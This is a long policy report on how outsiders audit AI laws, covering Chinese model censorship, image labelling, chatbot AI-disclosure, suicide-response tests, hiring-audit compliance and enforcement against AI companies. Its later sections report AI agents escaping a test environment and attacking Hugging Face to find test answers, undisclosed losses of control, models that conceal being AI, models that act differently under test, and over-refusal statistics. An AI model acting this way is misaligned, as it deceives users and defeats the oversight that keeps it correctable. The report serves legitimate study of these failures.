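The study counted only blocks by external filters, so Doubao's model may have refused many questions or given slanted answers despite its low figure.

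All five services blocked questions before the model began to answer, although Baidu-Chat did so only once. The other four blocked the same questions on all five attempts. All four blocked a question asked in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped later, after searching the web but before answering.

The services could also block an answer while the model was writing it or after it had finished. When someone asked Qwen who leads China, the model wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, and the service replaced it with a content warning. Blocking at this stage was much less consistent. The researchers found 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases. The model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions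 trigger the filter.

Because of this inconsistency, the result of an outside test depends on how many times it asks each question. If a service blocks its answer to a question 40% of the time, someone who asks once has a 60% chance of seeing no block, and someone who asks five times has an 8% chance. The result also depends on which statistic is reported. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but only about 42% of the 1,200 individual attempts.

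### Chinese models without their providers' filters

Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The download does not include the provider's external filters, so any remaining refusals probably come from the model's training.

Some political refusals remain. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) includes tests of two DeepSeek models on American cloud services, with the cloud companies' content filters switched off. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and their leaders. DeepSeek-V3 refused 35% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism, including China, and 7% of requests about five freer countries. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 30% and 4%. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover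 effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, cites an earlier study that ran R1 locally and also found censorship in the model itself. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports similar limits in Qwen.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also runs downloaded Chinese models on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) focuses on dangerous uses of the model, which dates from June 2026, and does not test its political answers. China's standard largely leaves such uses out of its 31 risks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop software attacks but did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

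This is weak evidence that Chinese developers train their models mainly for the risks that their regulator tests. CAISI tested the American models with their external filters on, while GLM-5.2 relied only on its training, so part of the difference may come from the filters. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer of the biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, so a developer's country alone doesn't explain the results.

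### Official positions in place of refusals

Refusal rates don't count answers that repeat government policy, which newer Chinese models often give. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, many reports described its refusals to discuss Tiananmen or the detention of Uyghurs. In February 2026, Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* described two studies of models that answered in Beijing's favour.

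Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports a much broader test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The company asked models released up to October 2026 hundreds of questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. But when asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and cited evidence from the United Nations and others.

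The Chinese models favoured China more when the question was in Chinese. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. An earlier paper, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found a sharper difference between languages, with DeepSeek-R1 producing the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, less in Traditional Chinese and almost none in English. Someone who tests a Chinese model only in English could therefore miss most of the bias.

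The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that between 17% and 41% of their answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). NewsGuard, which tracks false news, gave five Chinese chatbots ten false claims that favoured China. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time.

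These percentages cannot be compared directly. Ozerov's measure, for example, counts an answer as leaning towards China if it describes the government favourably from a Western liberal point of view. A true statement about the fall in Chinese poverty might count, although it would not fail NewsGuard's test. The studies also used different models and questions, so they do not prove that Chinese developers as a group have replaced refusals with official answers.

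### Answers about other countries

China's rules can also affect answers to questions that aren't about China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The subjects ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

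In the English test, excluding Taiwan, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 551 of 5,760 cases, or about 10%. This happened mostly on political questions and rarely on questions about food or geography. It did not depend on whether the country was friendly to China.

On the ten worst-affected topics, the average rate rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. The rate rose from 41% to 83% for Kimi K2.5, from 35% to 75% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 8% to 62% for GLM-5. For Qwen 3.5, it was about 14% in both languages. But Qwen did worst on questions about Taiwan, where it failed to give a useful answer 97.5% of the time. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

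CEIAS thinks the rules probably caused this behaviour, because they require developers to show that a model can recognise sensitive subjects and stay within approved limits. The standard's scoring also allows it, since the answer about Australia, though useless to the person who asked, is not a refusal and contains nothing the standard forbids. A developer could therefore meet the limits on both forbidden answers and excessive refusals by training its model to recite slogans.

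The experiment cannot show whether any developer did this deliberately. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. Some of those companies may have added their own instructions or used altered versions of the models.

### American models also avoid criticising some leaders

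The Oversight Board tested eight American models alongside the two from DeepSeek in March 2026. On average, the ten models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems about the countries that punish political criticism and 14% of those about the freer ones. The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where those countries' speech laws do not apply. The table gives results for eight of the models.

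| Model | Requests refused, five freer countries | Requests refused, five stricter countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping but wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump. Some of the refusals included the explanation that the model did not write such material about any political leader. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

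It is unclear why the models refused. They may have learned other countries' restrictions from their training data, which includes Chinese state media. Developers may also have trained them to be careful about countries where a protester could go to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, which fits the second explanation because people carry flyers at protests. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the Board's study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

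*Model Audit*, an online follow-up to a study of state media's influence on AI, also found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused similar shares of its questions, 23.8% and 22.5% respectively. The refusals often included a statement that the model did not interfere in other countries' affairs.

The Board's results show that a model can treat authoritarian leaders more gently without any law like China's, so the same pattern in a Chinese model is not enough to prove that the law caused it. The results do not make American and Chinese models equivalent, however. Pan and Xu asked for facts, and the American models almost always replied, whereas the Board asked for political attacks, which a company might avoid for many reasons. An American model that refuses to write a flyer against Xi may still explain what happened at Tiananmen, while the DeepSeek chat service blocked that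 question in Chinese every time.

### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Researchers measured all of these outputs without the companies' help, which is an advantage of output mandates. Anyone who kept the old questions can ask them again after an update to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. But a refusal rate does not show whether a company is obeying the law.

DeepSeek refused 36% of the 145 questions in Pan and Xu's study, but outsiders can't tell whether that meets the Chinese standard because they don't know which of the questions count as forbidden. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones. If 50 of the questions were forbidden, a model that exactly met both limits would refuse about 52 questions, or 36%. If 100 were forbidden, it would have to refuse at least 66% of the total, so 36% would be far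 too low. If only 20 were forbidden, it could refuse at most 18% (all 20, plus 5% of the other 125), so 36% would be far too high. Each provider also writes its own lists, so two companies could classify the same question differently and both pass their own tests.

The tested version may also fall outside the Interim Measures, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. GLM-5.3 Flash's criticism of China's human rights record would not show a breach if the model gave that answer only to users abroad. A test on an American server does not show what a user in Shanghai would see.

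Testing the Shanghai service creates the opposite problem, because an ordinary user sees only what the filter allows through, while the standard measures the qualified rate before any filter acts. Qwen's blocked answer about China's leader would look like a refusal to that user, although the model had answered. An outsider can sometimes get closer to the standard's measurement by downloading the weights, but the company may run a different version in its own service.

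A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Ozerov made models answer only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

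## Audits of disclosure, labelling and crisis-response duties

Some laws require a label on AI-generated images, a notice that a chatbot is a machine, or help for suicidal users. These laws cover much less than China's content rules. Outsiders can test whether a company complies, but compliance doesn't prove that users benefit. For example, a company can display a notice that nobody reads. Many of the tests took place before the relevant duty applied, so they show what companies did voluntarily.

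### Marks and labels on AI-generated images

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the AI Act's duty to add machine-readable marks took effect in August 2026. They had each generator make a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's, then checked the files for hidden watermarks and metadata (descriptive information stored with an image).

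Nineteen of the 50 systems marked at least some of their images, including eight of the ten whose companies had built their own models. Nine systems put a visible mark on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription. The number of systems with hidden marks may be higher than reported, because the researchers could have missed watermarks that developers kept secret.

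Watermarks were often missing when a model ran outside its developer's product. Five popular models run on the model-sharing site Hugging Face produced images with no detectable watermark, although some of their developers used watermarks elsewhere. The AI Act places the marking duty on whoever supplies the finished app, which may be a small company, but the model's developer is better placed to build in a watermark that is hard to remove.

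A machine-readable mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and shows a label. In October 2025, the news outlet Indicator made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator ran a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested four platforms in September 2026 by uploading 17 files from ten tools. The table shows the share of uploads that each platform labelled in the two later tests.

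| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram probably did improve. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used, though that is a small sample. But its labels are not always easy to see. In a larger sample of labelled Instagram posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of the labels appeared only in the post's description.

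By September the platforms were a bigger obstacle to labelling than the generators, at least for these ten tools. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, although they carried several kinds of mark. One cause is that companies use different places to record that a file is AI-generated. According to the standards body IPTC, Meta AI marked its images in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check in March. Platforms also removed most of the original marks during upload, which makes a fake harder to detect if someone downloads it and reposts it elsewhere.

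None of these results proves a breach of the law. Indicator was testing voluntary promises. *Watermarking* (2026) explains that the EU's grace period for systems already on the market, which a July regulation had made law, was still running in September. The platforms have a looser duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce risks such as harm to elections and lists labels as one way to do it. The AI Act's separate duty to disclose deepfakes exempts people who make them for purely personal purposes. An unlabelled fake can therefore reach millions of people without anyone breaking the law.

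These audits did not cover the platforms people use in mainland China, where AI labels have been compulsory since September 2025. China's labelling measures rely on other laws for their penalties, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026).

Auditing labels is easier with uploaded test files, which the tester knows are fake, than with a real feed, where the tester must first find the fakes. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August 2026, and three of them examined a sample of 500. Among the 400 sampled posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14, or 33%. The researchers had to discuss many posts before they agreed on a classification. They found no clear sign of AI in five posts that carried a platform's AI label, so they probably missed other convincing fakes too.

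Watermarked text is a further problem because readers may need the company's own software to detect the mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not require independent audits of watermarks, a shared test, or a detector outside the company's control. A company could add a mark that works badly, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

### What labels do to viewers

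Experiments testing labels on viewers have had mixed results. In their review of this research, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI-generated material and resist misinformation. Other studies found that labelling an image as AI-generated can make people doubt a true claim it accompanies. A 2026 paper by Clark and Lewandowsky reports that deepfake videos influenced viewers despite warnings.

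Labels can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI material that has no label. This matters because the platforms missed many fakes. About 11% of the posts in the "war" and "flood" sample were deepfakes. If the platforms labelled about 9% of those posts, as they did in the full collection, then roughly 8% of the unlabelled posts were still deepfakes. A missing label should therefore reassure viewers only slightly.

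AI labels show whether someone used AI to make an image, not whether its message is true. A charity that illustrates an accurate report with an AI-generated picture might receive a label, while a genuine photograph of an old flood posted with a false date would not. Some studies also found that labelled posts attract less engagement, which may give creators who want a large audience a reason to remove the label.

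### Chatbots that claim to be human

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) show the AI notice that appeared in small type on Character.AI's website in January 2026. They warn that users may stop noticing such text and that it cannot be shown during a phone call. Their main concern is whether the model itself truthfully discloses that it is an AI when asked.

One study put 20 versions of the question "Are you human?" to six text models under different system instructions, collecting 7,000 answers from each model. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most models nearly always disclosed that they were AI. When given a simple role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade the model to say it was AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. A further instruction to always disclose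 it raised the rate, but not above 25%.

The UK's AI Security Institute followed this with *RealityTest* (2026), which used questions from 784 people in 49 countries. Only 31% of the questions asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Others asked, for example, whether it was married or could join a video call. The institute put the direct questions to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, with GPT-4o at 13% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 92%. For six speech models, the range was 10% to 57%.

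The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so an audit that used a single phrasing could rank the models wrongly. Even the six best performers disclosed that they were AI only 3% to 27% of the time when the operator's instructions included "Never say you are AI."

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found the same weakness. The researchers told three models to keep up a human persona, then challenged each one 100 times with ordinary questions such as "Are you a bot?" None of the models ever admitted to being an AI.

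Operators can also improve disclosure through their instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models by giving them professional roles and asking how they had acquired their knowledge. They acknowledged being AI in 36.2% of answers, compared with more than 99% without a professional role. Some described medical training they never had. For the neurosurgeon role, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%.

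These figures do not measure legal compliance. The researchers wrote the models' instructions themselves and ran most of the tests before the EU's chatbot duty applied. Washington's rule against claims to be human is not yet in force. The two British tests also counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, although an evasion is not a claim to be human.

Unlike SB 243, Washington's rule will cover a chatbot that contradicts its own notice. Diep's results suggest that adding one sentence to the chatbot's instructions would be an easy first measure, but many answers would still lack a disclosure, so a court might expect the operator to do more. Because scammers will ignore the rule, Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to identify themselves whenever a user directly asks, whatever the operator's instructions. This would protect people from operators who break the law, provided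 that the scammers could not undo the training.

### Whether reminders protect users

Laws that require repeated reminders that a chatbot is a machine are based on the assumption that these reminders make people less attached to it. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. They think reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that the evidence "does not currently support" the assumption.

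The two researchers argue that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human. A teenager may believe that a chatbot will not judge them or tell the whole school. Reminding them that it is a machine repeats the reason they trusted it. The researchers do not oppose every reminder, but they want companies to choose the wording and timing carefully. They also called for research into how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). The harm they describe is plausible, but their paper does not report a trial of reminders.

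*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves, and felt more supported, when they believed that a chatbot was human. Telling people at the start that they are talking to an AI may therefore make them more careful with private information. But someone who has downloaded a companion app already knows that it uses AI, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reminding them three hours later, so the case for an initial notice is stronger than the case for repeated reminders.

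Other features of a companion app can also work against a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded themselves using five popular companion apps and found that all five had highly human-like designs. Replika shows its character living in a room and keeping a diary, which suggests that it has a life when the app is closed. Linky users receive unprompted messages from profiles that could be either people or AI characters, so they could not learn from a notice about one companion who had sent the other messages.

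### Replies to suicidal users

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both companion apps and general chatbots. Most of the team works for Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The team used a language model to play six people in distress, including teenagers and an elderly person, in conversations of 20 turns. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the 960 conversations and an explicit suicide plan in the other half. A second language model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as supplying a method, glorifying suicide or taking the place of professional care.

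| Service | Average harmful flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 12.0 to 17.4 | 58% to 95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 28% to 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10% to 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% to 23% |

Gemini's average is derived from the study's average of 5.0 for the four general chatbots. Even the two safest services were flagged for harm at least once in nearly half of their conversations. Grok's poor result shows that a law covering only products marketed as companions would miss part of the danger.

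The gap between the best and worst services is large, but the exact figures are less certain. One of the three Character.AI characters was a "Bully Cheerleader", which the researchers chose for its hostility. GPT-5.4, which judged the conversations, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, so it may have scored that model too leniently. Six professionals reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check GPT-5.4's decisions on the conversations.

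The researchers carried out this work between May and July 2026. New York's companion law had been in force since November 2025, according to the National Law Review, and SB 243 since January 2026, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026). But the simulated users were Singaporean, and companies may use different safeguards in different countries, so the test shows that popular services can respond dangerously but does not establish that they broke American law. A reminder every three hours would probably not have helped, because most people would finish a 20-turn conversation long before the first one appeared.

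Older tests found problems even with referrals, the simplest step. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, published in 2025, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific emergency number. Claude and Character.AI did so two messages after the user revealed suicidal thoughts. A review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports that newer models respond much better to direct statements such as "I want to end it." But it cites a test with a fictional 13-year-old in which a chatbot gave harmful answers 44% of the time.

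Surveys suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey relied on self-reports, and some teenagers may have misremembered or mistaken a clumsy reply for encouragement. A conversation log could settle such a case, but usually only the user and the company have one.

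### Why a notice is easier to verify than a good reply

Two inspectors who opened the same app would nearly always agree on whether it showed a fixed notice, and they could check dozens of apps in a day. Timed reminders take longer to check. The law firm Davis Polk finds the same uncertainty about pauses in New York's law as in California's.

Liao and colleagues needed 19,200 replies to people in distress for their assessment, and the meaning of each reply depended on the messages before it. "I'm always here for you" might comfort someone after a bad day, but could be dangerous if the user has just said they have stopped talking to their family. Experts also disagree about how to define the categories. Only four of the six professionals accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", and only four accepted the definition of early warning signs.

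Any pass mark involves a similar judgement. Under the study's scoring rules, a chatbot "partially recognised" the danger if it responded appropriately to just three of 20 messages that showed a risk of suicide. A regulator could choose a stricter rule, but it would have to defend that choice to companies and perhaps to a court.

A law can make crisis response easier to audit by requiring a referral to a crisis line, which software can detect. But a chatbot that gives the telephone number and then describes a method of suicide in its next reply would still pass a test that checks only for the referral.

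The existing laws leave much of the compliance standard undefined. According to Davis Polk, New York's law does not define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what counts as a reasonable effort beyond referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and ZwillGen infers that a simple keyword filter will not be enough. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says it is unclear how effective a company's safeguards must be to comply with California's law.

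*When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that companies should have to show that their chatbots recognise warning signs and respond safely, in repeated tests and after every major update. California has moved in that direction with Adam's Law, which will require operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, according to Brinsa (2026) in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*. To judge whether an assessment was adequate, an auditor would still need long test conversations and would have to decide how many dangerous replies are too many.

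## The compliance record of process laws

New York City's experience shows that checking whether a company has published a document is not always easier than judging thousands of replies from a chatbot. The city's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, so it has a longer record than any law on frontier models.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort candidates for a job or promotion. An employer in the city that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a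 ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its ratio is very low.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices in October and November 2023. Acting as job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted audits. The students may have missed some documents, because employers put them in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files.

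### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether that describes its hiring. Two companies could use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, explains that employers can properly consider themselves exempt if they make sure human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

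The researchers call this problem *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because a missing audit has several possible explanations.

| Why a searcher finds no audit | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such software | No |
| It uses the software but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it decided wrongly |
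| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Probably |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It posted the audit where the searcher did not look | Probably not |

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But an applicant who receives no notice usually cannot tell that software screened the application, and so does not know there is a reason to complain. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published their study.

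The audits that employers published had suspiciously good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

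An employer with bad audit results has a reason to hide them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. As Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning duties predicts, such an employer will look for problems only if the penalty for not looking is large. In New York, it also needs a large penalty to make it publish the problems it finds.

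### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

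The department could therefore have found more problems under the law as it stood. Better inspectors would not solve the whole problem, because the employer in any of the 17 cases might answer that its software falls outside the law. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would close the loophole for employers and let applicants sue both them and the software's makers.

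### The first complaint under SB 53

California's SB 53 mostly avoids this loophole because its coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A company as large as OpenAI can't plausibly say the law doesn't apply to it. The first public dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed the framework it published.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the system card, OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI was not certain that the model could carry out serious attacks, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests.

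The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law. As Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI had added other safeguards, such as a monitor for hacking requests, but those mainly protect against malicious users.

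OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card.

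Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of autonomous work. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

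The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote there that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at CAISI, the US government centre, saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of complex attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was very good at sabotage when told to do it but rarely deceived anyone covertly.

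A court would have to decide what the framework meant before it could use any of this evidence. If a developer can settle the meaning of its own framework in a document it publishes at release, the duty to follow the framework is weak. If courts read unclear wording against the developer, developers have a reason to write more precisely, though they could also promise less.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has apparently taken no public action on the complaint since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

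### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

A more serious case began in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

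SB 53 did not cover the attack because its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called in August for the law to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

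California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the company in September and served it with a subpoena at the end of that month, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records. He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption.

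Much of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI has admitted that its models bypassed their controls and says it has been strengthening its test environments and monitoring.

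The possible penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The total would be roughly $270,000 if the court counted only the 50-odd incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state is also asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, and those orders could affect OpenAI more than a small fine would.

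### The FTC's subpoenas

Federal regulators are also relying on a general law. The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, even if no AI statute applies. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents on 14 October.

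Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Curi's anonymous source. The FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to question executives and to send demands to other AI organisations.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC will compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Such a comparison is a more ordinary use of its powers than its proposed statement on accuracy, because it concerns a company's claims about its own conduct. A court can check a claim that "we monitor every experiment" against the company's records without deciding which political answers are neutral.

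The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, so the subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law. A group of state attorneys general has also written to OpenAI, asserting that the company may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

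General consumer law and process mandates can reinforce each other. A company that never mentions safety gives the FTC little to test for deception, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and a report on each model. The FTC could then test the factual claims in those documents. An honest but inadequate plan is harder to challenge as deceptive, though the FTC could try to show that the company's practices were unfair.

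### The EU AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office has acted quickly since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed a week later that more than 30 providers had received one. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The Commission can fine companies for misleading answers.

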